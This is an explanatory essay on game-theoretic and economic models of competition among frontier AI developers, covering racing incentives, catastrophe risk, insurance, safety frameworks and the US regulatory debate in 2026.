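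The cancellation depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the rival will go ahead whatever the firm does. Tan acknowledges that in an earlier model, where players decide whether to race before the race begins, a large enough danger can make mutual restraint stable. The second is that the danger is the same whoever deploys. If the firm could win only by skipping tests, and this raised the probability of catastrophe from 30% to 50%, winning would be worth 50 − 150 = −100 and losing −90, so the firm would rather lose. If the catastrophe's cost were 3,000, losing would be much better than winning (−900 against −1,450). So when a firm's own haste adds to the danger, a larger catastrophe gives it more reason to hold back, though how much more remains to be worked out.

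### How much delay a racing firm will accept

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable, and keeps to that share throughout. It uses another 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

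Gan defines a catastrophe as a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. It destroys everything every firm has at stake, no matter whose model caused it. Gan measures the danger as a hazard, the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs if it has not occurred already. The cumulative hazard *H* is the hazard added up over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). A cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a probability of 75%.

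Part of the hazard comes from having a powerful model in use, and part from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both, and early findings continue to protect people later. Slower development therefore lets firms reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also means the world spends more months with dangerous models. The "value of a month", *V*, is the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay.

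If a firm arrives one month later than planned, its profits are worth less by a proportion *r*, the monthly discount rate. The firm is also less likely to win the prize, the extra profit that goes to the commercial leader. Each month of head start raises a firm's odds against a rival by a proportion of roughly κ, which measures how much the market rewards early arrival. If *N* equal firms each have a 1/*N* chance of winning, a month's delay lowers the firm's chance by κ × (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*).

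To compare this loss with the others, Gan expresses it as a fraction of the firm's expected payoff, which gives κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Here π is the prize's share of everything the firms together have at stake, which is the prize plus the value each firm would keep if it lost the contest but avoided a catastrophe.

In return for these losses, the firm gets a lower chance of catastrophe. If all *N* firms delayed by a month, cumulative hazard would fall by *V*, so one firm's delay removes only *V*/*N*. The firm accepts the month if

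*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*,

or, after multiplying by *N*,

*V* ≥ *N*r + κ(*N* − 1)π.

A rule that sets the same research share for every firm changes both sides of this comparison. The firms all arrive together, no firm's chance of the prize changes, and the delay removes the full *V*. The firms as a group should therefore accept another month of delay whenever *V* ≥ *r*.

Gan sets *r* at 0.25% a month (3% a year), κ at 0.075, and the prize at three times each firm's other stake, so that π = 3/(3 + *N*). With this κ, a year's head start multiplies a firm's odds against a rival by 2.5. The table gives the resulting hurdles, the smallest reductions in cumulative hazard for which a firm would accept another month of delay:

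| | *N*r | κ(*N* − 1)π | Hurdle per month | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing firms | 0.50% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing firms | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing firms | 1.00% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three firms under a common rule | – | – | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

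Most of the hurdle comes from the prize. A fourth firm shrinks each firm's share of the prize, but it also gives the others one more rival to take customers from, and the second effect is larger.

With three racing firms, the hurdle is 33 times as high as under a common rule. If all three delayed another month, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%. This would be well worth it for the firms as a group, since a month costs them only a quarter of a percent of their value. But no firm will slow down further on its own, because it would bear the full cost of its delay and get only a third of the benefit.

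Firms that spend only 0.06% of their computing on research can still complete the takeoff in 69 months because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. By the end, each firm has nearly 3,000 times as much computing power as at the start. Delay also reduces a firm's payoff very little in the model. The payoff excludes revenue from customers, so a firm loses nothing by selling older models for five years. If a common rule could delay arrival by no more than a year, the best one would stretch the takeoff to 30 months and leave a 47% probability of catastrophe.

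Racing firms also undo part of any gain in safety. In Gan's model, when every firm's safety research rises from 5% to 25% of its computing, the firms respond by shifting the rest of their computing from serving customers to capability research. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but it would be 4% under a common rule with the same amount of safety research. If safety research itself becomes more productive, the faster race cancels between a quarter and a third of the improvement.

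### Restraint by one firm and publication by all

A single careful firm does not reduce the risk much in this model. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06% and keeps it there, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. Milder restraint achieves a similar share. If one firm limits itself to 10%, the probability falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three did the same.

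Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to safety, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, when one of *N* firms slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times each firm's other stake, and speed up if it is less. With two firms the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three firms the prize must be more than three times the other stake, and with four firms more than eight times. Rivals are therefore more likely to follow one developer's safety pledge when the industry has fewer firms.

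If every firm immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, no firm could get ahead, and the contest for the prize would disappear. Each firm's research would also advance all the others and increase the danger they face. A firm considering whether to speed up would therefore have to weigh the whole increase in the hazard against a gain from earlier arrival that it shared in the same proportion. Its hurdle would fall to *r*, the same as under a common rule, even if nobody set a speed limit.

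This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information made races more dangerous, because the two models deal with different kinds of information. Armstrong's teams learn how far ahead their rivals are but still have to catch up by themselves, while Gan's firms receive the discoveries themselves, so no firm has a lead to defend.

Real publication falls well short of this. A firm that publishes a few months late keeps a head start for that long, which brings back part of the contest, and so does keeping some research private. Foreign firms could also use whatever the domestic ones publish. The open-weight models of 2026 meet none of Gan's conditions in full, since a developer can publish a model's weights without explaining how it trained them. The calculation also leaves out the danger that criminals will misuse what the firms publish. A firm that gave away every discovery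 at once might also find it hard to raise billions of dollars for the next one.

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, considers a firm that has found a dangerous capability in its own model and can warn the people who would have to defend against it. The warning also reveals the firm's progress to a rival, which may then invest sooner. If the firm gains nothing from the warning except a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, it will issue the warning only when the benefit outweighs the harm from the rival's reaction, so such warnings lower the expected risk. That guarantee can fail if firms are paid to report, because a firm may then issue a warning for the money even when the rival's response does more harm than the warning prevents.

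### The assumptions behind the numbers

The 75% is an input, so its contrast with the 6% should not be read as a forecast. The figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a policy proposal of August 2026, as do the 18 months and the three companies. The AI Futures Project gave these figures "for the sake of example" and described itself as "highly uncertain about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty". Gan derived how quickly safety research reduces risk from the proposal's guess that strict regulation could bring the risk down to about 40%.

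Gan then assumed that racing firms spend half their computing on capability research, and chose the value of κ that would make this worthwhile. So the first half of the comparison, a race that takes 18 months and ends in catastrophe three times out of four, was built into the model. The model's contribution is the second half, which shows what the same firms would do under a common rule if the inputs were right.

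The contrast shrinks if a full-speed takeoff is assumed to be less risky. If the risk is 25%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%, and a racing firm's hurdle is about 7 times the common rule's instead of 33 times. Below about 12%, no value of κ produces the assumed race, because firms that cared only about discounting and their own share of the danger would already go faster than in that race. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5% to 10%, but they do not settle which input is right because they do not ask about a full-speed takeoff, which is presumably more dangerous than the average future the respondents had in mind.

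It is also hard to say how much of the danger comes from the contest for the prize. Rivalry has a second effect in the model, which is that each of three firms counts only a third of the hazard it adds. (This is the part of the safety externality that falls on the other firms. Gan leaves out harm to the public altogether.) The four possible combinations give these probabilities of catastrophe:

| | Firm counts a third of the hazard it adds | Firm counts all of it |
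|---|---|---|
| Early arrival helps win the prize | 75% | 33% |
| Early arrival makes no difference to the prize | 12% | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common rule's 6%. If each firm is first made to count all the hazard it adds, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's share of the reduction averages 65% across the two orders. With the 25% input, the corresponding shares are 69%, 20% and 44%. Neither order is the correct one, because the two effects multiply each other. A firm that ignores two-thirds of the danger will run three times as much of it for the same prize. Quoting the 91% alone therefore overstates how much the prize matters in the model.

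The effect of adding firms also depends on how the model divides the hazard among them. In the main version, each firm carries 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so a fourth firm adds no danger unless it makes the others go faster. This isolates the effect on incentives, but it is an odd assumption. If the danger is that an AI model escapes its developer's control, a fourth developer is one more place where that can happen.

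Gan therefore also tries a version in which every firm brings its own fixed hazard. With the same κ and prize, the hurdle is then about 7.5% for two firms, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Each firm is least careful when there are three firms, and becomes slightly more careful as others join. In the calculations, total risk still rises with each added firm, from one to five, because there are more sources of danger. So the claim that more firms mean more total risk is better supported than the claim that they make each firm more reckless.

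Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' version of the second claim assumes that the industry's total resources are fixed, whereas Gan gives each new firm its own computing power. A fixed total fits 2026, when chips are scarce and a newcomer has to take some from other firms. Over several years, though, new firms can also attract money for factories and data centres that nobody would otherwise have built.

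Two assumptions matter most. The first is that arriving early brings a lasting reward. If the market rewarded a head start half as strongly as Gan supposes, three firms would spend 8% of their computing on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%. The probability would be about the same if the prize were only as large as each firm's other stake instead of three times as large. A platform company with a valuable existing business would therefore have reason to be more careful, as long as it believed that a catastrophe would destroy that business too. The lead has changed often since 2023, which suggests that the reward has been fairly weak so far. But the model's takeoff period begins roughly when AI takes over AI research, and the reward may be much stronger from then on.

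The second assumption is that more time lets researchers make AI safer. If they learned nothing during a delay, each extra month would only prolong the exposure to dangerous models, and neither racing firms nor firms under a common rule would slow down. A very short takeoff also weakens the case for delay. When Gan shortens the takeoff to 9 months and leaves the reward for early arrival unchanged, racing firms put all the computing they can into capability research.

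The firms in Gan's model also choose their research shares once and never revise them, so they cannot slow down on condition that a rival does the same, or speed up again if the rival breaks its word. Real firms watch one another constantly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can react to each other in this way. In that model, a high enough risk of disaster rules out a race that never ends.

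## The view that a few rivals can keep each other careful

Firms may slow down in response to one another, which supports the more hopeful view that a few large rivals can keep each other careful. On this view, each rival has a great deal to lose from a disaster, customers and insurers pay for reliability, and firms copy each other's good practices.

When there are fewer firms, each bears a larger share of a loss that hits the whole industry. Suppose a serious accident turned the public against all AI companies and cost the industry $300 billion in future profits. One of three equal firms would lose $100 billion, while one of thirty would lose only $10 billion and have much less reason to prevent the accident. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls such an event an "AI Three Mile Island", after the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power plant. But even one of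 three firms would ignore the two-thirds of the loss that fell on its rivals, and Trout treats the industry's reputation as something each firm would like the others to protect.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who doubt that AI developers can restrain themselves often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that this description is wrong if the chance of disaster is high enough.

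In the essay's model, two sides decide whether to build AI far more capable than people. Winning is worth *W*, and losing costs the same amount. If both build, each is equally likely to win. The winner loses control of its AI with probability *q*, which costs both sides *D*. With *W* = 10 and *D* = 90, one side can expect these payoffs:

| | 5% chance of disaster | 20% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
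| Neither side builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only this side builds | 5 | −10 |
| Both sides build | −4.5 | −18 |
| Only the other side builds | −14 | −26 |

At 5%, building is better for each side whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, each side should build if the other builds and hold back if the other holds back. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. Restraint is then stable as long as each side trusts the other to hold back.

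The game becomes a stag hunt when building alone is worse than not building, which happens when *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), or 10% in the example. The essay uses this result to dispute the commentator Hunter Ash's claim that deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is "well north of 50%". That would be true only for someone who thinks winning is at least as good as disaster is bad. Musk and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, have both put the danger at 10% or more, so by their own estimates they may be in a stag hunt. One reader objected that a decision-maker who hopes AI will cure ageing might value winning much more highly, which would raise the threshold.

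Whether rivals keep each other careful also depends on whether two projects are more dangerous than one. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) considers two players who can each start a process in which AI designs better AI, which designs still better AI. A player who starts it gains a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage of *d* to both players. If the damage from two projects adds up, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only when *d* is between 0.5 and 1. When *d* is below 0.5, both players gain from going ahead, and when it is above 1, each should choose not to start, whatever the other does.

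If this kind of AI is either safe or unsafe whoever builds it, a second project adds no danger. The game is then not a prisoner's dilemma at any value of *d*, and it is a stag hunt when *d* is above 1. Conitzer compares the players to neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Each lights candles because, if the house is that flammable, the other's candles would burn it down anyway. They may have fallen into this habit when candles were small and harmless, just as AI companies got used to pushing ahead with weaker models.

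The earlier example of firms racing to AGI at an expected loss is also a stag hunt, because each firm should build AGI only if a rival will. So the two camps can agree on the payoffs and still disagree about whether firms already in a race can come to trust each other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, an effect missing from models in which firms choose only once and at the same time.

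### When two firms will slow down by themselves

Fudenberg and Koh include such reactions in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, each of two firms chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability grows at the speed it chooses. A safety threshold, which stands for the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. When the more capable firm is above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can occur at rate λ. Firms that have reached the threshold can avoid this danger by pacing, or developing at speed *g*.

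A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. If both firms race, their profits therefore grow at α − β, and if both pace, at *g*(α − β). With a discount rate *r* and a constant λ, the value of the firm for each unit of its current profit is:

- 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) if both pace
- 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) if both race

Suppose *r* is 0.15 a year, α is 0.20, β is 0.10 and *g* is 0.5. Joint pacing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10, and joint racing is worth 1/(0.05 + λ). The two are equal when λ is 0.05, or roughly a 5% chance of disaster a year. Above that, both firms earn more if both pace.

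This calculation compares only outcomes in which the firms do the same thing. Pacing lasts only if neither firm can gain by speeding up alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing meets this condition at the same hazard of 0.05 if the firms can see each other's capabilities. The rival can then start racing as soon as a firm speeds up, so that firm gets no head start and receives the value of joint racing.

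Racing can be stable at the same hazard, however. If its rival slows down too, a firm that slows from 1 to *g* gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β), or 0.05. If the rival keeps racing, the firm gives up (1 − *g*)α, or 0.10, because it also loses ground. These two amounts divide the possibilities into three regions:

| Hazard per year in the example | Stable strategies |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Only racing |
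| From 0.05 to 0.10 | Racing and pacing |
| Above 0.10 | Only pacing |

In the middle region, the firms face something like a stag hunt, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. Above 0.10, a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never will, because only the leader's capability creates danger.

Both cutoffs rise in proportion to the profit that speed brings, so firms in a more lucrative race will accept more danger before they slow down. Faster safety research lowers the cutoffs. If *g* were 0.8, they would be 0.02 and 0.04, because pacing would cost the firms less speed. (In Gan's model, where firms cannot react to each other, racing firms speed up when safety research improves.)

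Restraint is harder when capabilities are already far ahead of safety. At a hazard of 0.08, two equally advanced firms in the example would pause for up to 2.3 years to let safety catch up. If safety needed longer than that, they would race forever, because the pause would sacrifice too much growth and leave them exposed to the risk from existing models for too long.

The firms also care only about their own profits. At a hazard of 0.04, both would race even if the disaster would kill millions of people. Competition can therefore restrain the firms in this model, but it doesn't remove the safety externality.

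### Hidden progress and mistrust

Frontier developers use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may not notice at once that a firm has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a lag between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead that its rival cannot easily close. Whatever the lag, pacing never lasts below the lower cutoff and can last above the upper one. Between the two cutoffs, pacing is stable only if the lag is short enough.

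In the example, the longest lag that still allows pacing is about two years at a hazard of 0.06, one year at 0.055 and ten weeks at 0.051. Companies usually release models within months, which would meet the two longer limits. The real limits may be shorter, though, because a firm's own progress adds only 20% a year to its profit in the example, and the leading laboratories' revenue has grown much faster. If every rate, including the hazard, were ten times as high, the one-year limit would shrink to about five weeks. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside organisation such as METR, which tests AI models, track their internal progress.

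Seeing a rival's progress is not enough to keep a firm careful if it suspects that the rival will never stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this problem, assuming that the danger comes from developing AI, not from using it, and that a firm that stops cannot start again. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race forever. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

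Faster monitoring can make things worse when trust is moderate, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped has a reason to wait and stop second. Hassabis and Amodei both said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if their competitors did too. In this model, neither statement would help much unless the other firm believed it.

### Misjudging the danger

So far the firms have known how dangerous their work is. Suppose instead that the true hazard is 0.08 a year, but one firm thinks it is 0.04. That firm values joint racing at 11.1 and joint pacing at 10, so it races. Its better-informed rival then races too, because at 0.08 racing is the best response to a firm that never slows down. Each firm ends up with a value of 7.7, when it would have had 10 if both had paced.

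A single firm that badly underestimates the danger can start a race, which is a good reason to prefer few firms to many. If each firm independently had a 10% chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one did would be 27% with three firms and 65% with ten. The advantage of having few firms is smaller if firms make the same mistakes, which is likely when they hire from one another and use similar tests.

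Many of the competing firms may also be optimistic. Trout expects overconfidence in a young industry with many venture-backed companies. Trout also expects a winner's curse, in which the highest bidder in an auction tends to be the one who overestimated the prize. Similarly, the people who invest most in AI may be those who expect the most from it and worry least.

Careful measurement doesn't fully solve the problem. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" when it revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to establish that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish.

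### What customers and insurers pay for

Tan argues that a firm may ignore a catastrophe that it would suffer anyway if a rival caused it. A loss that falls only on the firm responsible gives that firm more reason to be careful. In Tan's model, players no longer deploy AGI at an expected loss if whoever deploys it is liable for twice the damage each player would suffer. Customers and insurers can also impose losses on the responsible firm alone, though much smaller ones.

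*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of an AI model and several competing businesses that use it, such as travel agencies whose chatbot sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies face fines or lose reputation when this happens. The provider does not, but it can charge more for a safer model. Both can buy extra safety training. The provider's training helps every agency, while an agency's own training helps only that agency.

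Competition leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency that makes fewer costly mistakes also takes business from the others. Tsoy's formulas imply that with five agencies offering fairly similar services (0.5 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1), an agency gains 2.3 times as much from lowering its accident costs as the whole industry does. But strong competition can reduce total investment in safety by cutting the agencies' profits.

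The provider may invest too little in safety because it keeps only part of the value its safety work creates for the agencies. If it charges a flat subscription and has half the bargaining power, it keeps half. The agencies would be willing to pay jointly for more safety, but they don't because each negotiates its own fee. In the model, a minimum safety standard would raise investment, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

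Tsoy models everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks. The model has only one provider, so it cannot show how rivalry between frontier developers affects their work on safety. Still, Tsoy identifies a real commercial reward for reliability, which the race models leave out.

That reward gives companies a much stronger reason to prevent harm to the customer than harm to anyone else. A bank will pay for a model that does not mislead its clients, but it gains little from a model that refuses to help a stranger attack a hospital's computers. Some customers want fewer limits. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) treats Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department as an example of how much safety limits can hurt a company.

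Insurers could in principle fill this gap, since liability policies pay for harm to third parties. They can charge careless firms more, inspect them, or refuse to cover them. So far, though, many insurers seem more interested in avoiding the risk. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators to let them exclude AI from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer, Alana McMullin, who expects insurers to quickly add some AI exclusion to most kinds of business insurance. She also thinks some insurers may cover the risk for an extra premium.

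Exclusions could make business customers more demanding, because they would have to pay for a model's mistakes themselves. They would do little about a catastrophe whose victims have no contract with the developer. Trout thinks insurers could do the most good in exactly such cases, but only if the law required developers to buy cover. The proposal favours a single specialised insurer for the few major developers, ideally one that they own jointly. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents and have a financial reason to watch them. (Trout works for a company that insures AI.)

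### Anthropic's "race to the top"

An important part of Anthropic's case for competing at the frontier is that a successful careful developer can lead others to improve, which it calls a "race to the top". The company also argues that powerful AI will arrive whether or not careful developers take part. In September 2023, it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities, and hoped that competitors and lawmakers would copy the idea.

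Much of this happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, according to Anthropic, and some companies built similar filters to block help with biological weapons. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted such frameworks. California, New York and the European Union have since made frontier developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

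But the order of events does not prove that Anthropic caused the later ones. Dubach points out that companies under similar pressure from governments might have written similar documents anyway. This explanation is plausible for many of the later frameworks, because sixteen companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one. It is weaker for OpenAI, which published its framework five months before the summit. The filters are better evidence of a race to the top than the documents are, because a filter costs money and can annoy customers.

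Firms can also copy a rival that weakens its commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic removed language that had implied it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, arguing that it would fall behind less careful developers if it slowed down alone. Its earlier policy already contained an adjustment clause, which allowed it to relax safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also welcome Anthropic's new promise that, if it has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards work better, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is comparable.

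The condition about cost limits which safeguards can spread through imitation. Anthropic says it could afford its current safeguards without help from others, but that stronger ones might be impossible unless the whole industry or governments acted. It cites a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model. The research organisation RAND considers that standard "currently not possible" to meet. Imitation can spread a safeguard that a firm can afford while its rivals do without it, but the most expensive safeguards would have to spread some other way, such as through a common rule.

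## Three views of why firms resist or seek strict rules

A common rule could spread safeguards that no firm will pay for alone, because it would make every firm pay for them. Yet some frontier developers ask for strict rules while others fight them, and critics suspect both of self-interest. A rule can lower a developer's profits in some ways and raise them in others.

### What a rule costs a developer

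The cost of delay depends on how close a developer's rivals are. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argues that a developer recovers much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up and push profit margins down. Willison (2026) quotes his warning that "every week of delay" shortens that period. OpenAI hired Ball as its head of strategic futures in the same month, June 2026, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*.

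Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month until a rival matches it, four months after the planned release. If the developer releases on time, it makes a $1 billion profit. If a rule delays only the developer by a month, it breaks even. But if the rule delays the rival by a month too, the developer still gets its four months and makes the same $1 billion a month later. A developer therefore has far more reason to oppose a delay that its closest competitors escape than one they share, which helps explain why arguments about AI rules so often turn to China.

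Disclosure can give away secrets. A published test result shows rivals what a new model can do, and a full description of a filter may help people get around it. In Ding's model of safety warnings, a firm that reveals a danger also reveals its own progress. Written estimates of harm can also embarrass a company later, as Meta's projections of its revenue from scam advertisements did.

Liability makes a firm pay for the harm it causes others. A release that is profitable when the firm pays for a tenth of the damage can lose money when the firm pays for all of it. A law that made the firm pay in full would remove the safety externality, so the public would want it and the firm would oppose it.

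### What a rule can do for a developer

If every competitor has to spend a month on tests, a careful firm no longer loses customers to a careless one. The firm gains even more if it already runs the tests, because then only its rivals have to change.

Rules may also win public trust, which companies need in order to build data centres near people's homes. The investor Gavin Baker blames Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for turning the public against AI with his warnings. Amodei replied that the cause was "a crisis of trust" that no marketing campaign could repair, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Amodei thinks companies must earn that trust by delivering real benefits, such as cures for diseases. Outside inspection could also help if people believed the inspectors.

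A federal law could preempt state law, which means it would stop states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. A company that asks for one set of national rules in place of many state ones may want more regulation or less, since a weak federal law could override stricter state laws. Amodei wrote in August 2026 that six months earlier most of the industry had wanted to block all state regulation without putting any federal rules in its place.

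Clear rules also protect firms from sudden government decisions. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, soon after a government directive had forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The White House had no specific legal authority or published thresholds for an earlier intervention over Mythos, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supports clear regulation and told Axios in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

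### The view that strict rules do more harm than good

Most opponents of strict rules accept some role for government. An OpenAI spokesperson, for example, called for a "coherent national framework" that would let officials evaluate new models quickly, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). But these opponents object to measures such as mandatory approval before each release, because they expect such measures to do more harm than they prevent.

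Opponents of strict rules point out that the risks are uncertain. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg observes that people have been able to make dangerous compounds for decades and have rarely caused serious harm with them. He would control the physical materials and adjust the strategy if AI began to cause harm. Waiting for harm to appear is reasonable when the first cases are likely to be small, but it is much riskier with biological weapons, because the first case could kill a great many people.

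Amodei used to make a similar argument about uncertainty. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says a law written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real dangers because nobody knew what form they would take. He also says Anthropic learned from its own safety framework that a company following a fixed list of requirements can spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that hardly matter. Anthropic therefore supported laws in 2025 that required little beyond disclosure.

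By June 2026 Amodei thought there was enough evidence to justify rules, mainly because an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had shown how much damage AI could do to computer security. He now wants outside testers to examine the most powerful models for the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed. Amodei and Zuckerberg both think rules should follow evidence, but they disagree about how much evidence there is.

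A second complaint concerns the growing number of state laws. In October 2025, David Sacks, an investor and then the White House's "AI czar", blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). If states demand different tests, a company that sells nationally has to pass them all. The burden is much smaller if several states ask for roughly the same documents.

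The argument that gets most attention in Washington is that strict rules would give China the lead in AI. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of one kind of programming, at roughly 40% lower cost. Sacks pointed to bans on new data centres and proposals for federal approval of models, and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He credits "permissionless innovation" with winning the internet for America. Zuckerberg thinks delaying American releases by even a month could add significant risk to the country's lead.

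The effect of a delay on the American lead is easy to exaggerate. Raschka measured a 93-day gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight model, which is Chinese. If American developers had to hold back every new model for 30 days, that gap would shrink to about 63 days, but it would not shrink by another 30 days with the next model, provided that the developers kept working while they waited. The gap could shrink further if lower revenue left them with less to spend on research. But some Chinese developers may rely on distillation, training one model on another's answers, and they would also have to wait 30 days longer for the American models.

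Zuckerberg also writes that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months, and that even a two-month lead is very valuable. The first claim weakens his case against delay, because a country that falls a month behind could catch up by copying. A short delay would do lasting damage mainly if the leader's AI could improve itself faster than others could copy it. Zuckerberg takes that possibility seriously, and wants several laboratories to reach self-improving AI at about the same time.

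Kahn adds that China already has some AI laws that are stricter than those in the United States, such as on labelling AI-generated content. But American regulators cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights, so a purely domestic rule would not address that danger.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm also known as a16z, is especially concerned about the burden on start-ups, which it calls "little tech". Its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, made this case in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*. Start-ups often build on open-weight models because they cannot afford to train their own. According to a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, 80% of developers who build with open-source AI tools already use Chinese ones. The firm fears that restrictions on American open models would push the rest to Chinese tools too.

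In July 2026 the firm joined Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others in signing *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter against "premature restrictions on open models". The letter admits that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. The signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft rents out the computers that models run on.

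Instead of compulsory approval, Zuckerberg proposes that developers give the government versions of new models during training and provide engineers to help repair vital systems before the models are released. Meta is also giving its independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria and check each release against them. Early access would take Meta little time. It would help much more against cyberattacks, because engineers can repair software in advance, than against a model that its developer cannot control.

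Sacks's side has not fully won over the administration he advises. The White House was already delaying models in June, and Amodei wrote in August that it was reportedly planning tests before release, an approach he supports. Sacks called an agency for such testing a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. Kahn answers that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison shows that competition can survive regulation, but a restaurant costs far less to open than a frontier laboratory and does not need an inspector's approval for each new dish.

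### The view that strict rules protect incumbents

Sacks also argues that Anthropic wants strict rules because they would hurt its competitors. Rules shield established firms from newcomers when much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller firm's revenue. This effect is called incumbent protection. If a testing rule cost every developer $20 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.03% of its revenue, based on its August 2026 rate of $65 billion a year. A start-up with $100 million in annual revenue would pay 20%.

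Critics usually call this regulatory capture, but that term applies only when an industry's own influence makes rules or their enforcement serve it at the public's expense. A safety rule can protect incumbents by accident, or protect them and still do more good than harm, so the arithmetic above does not show why anyone supports one.

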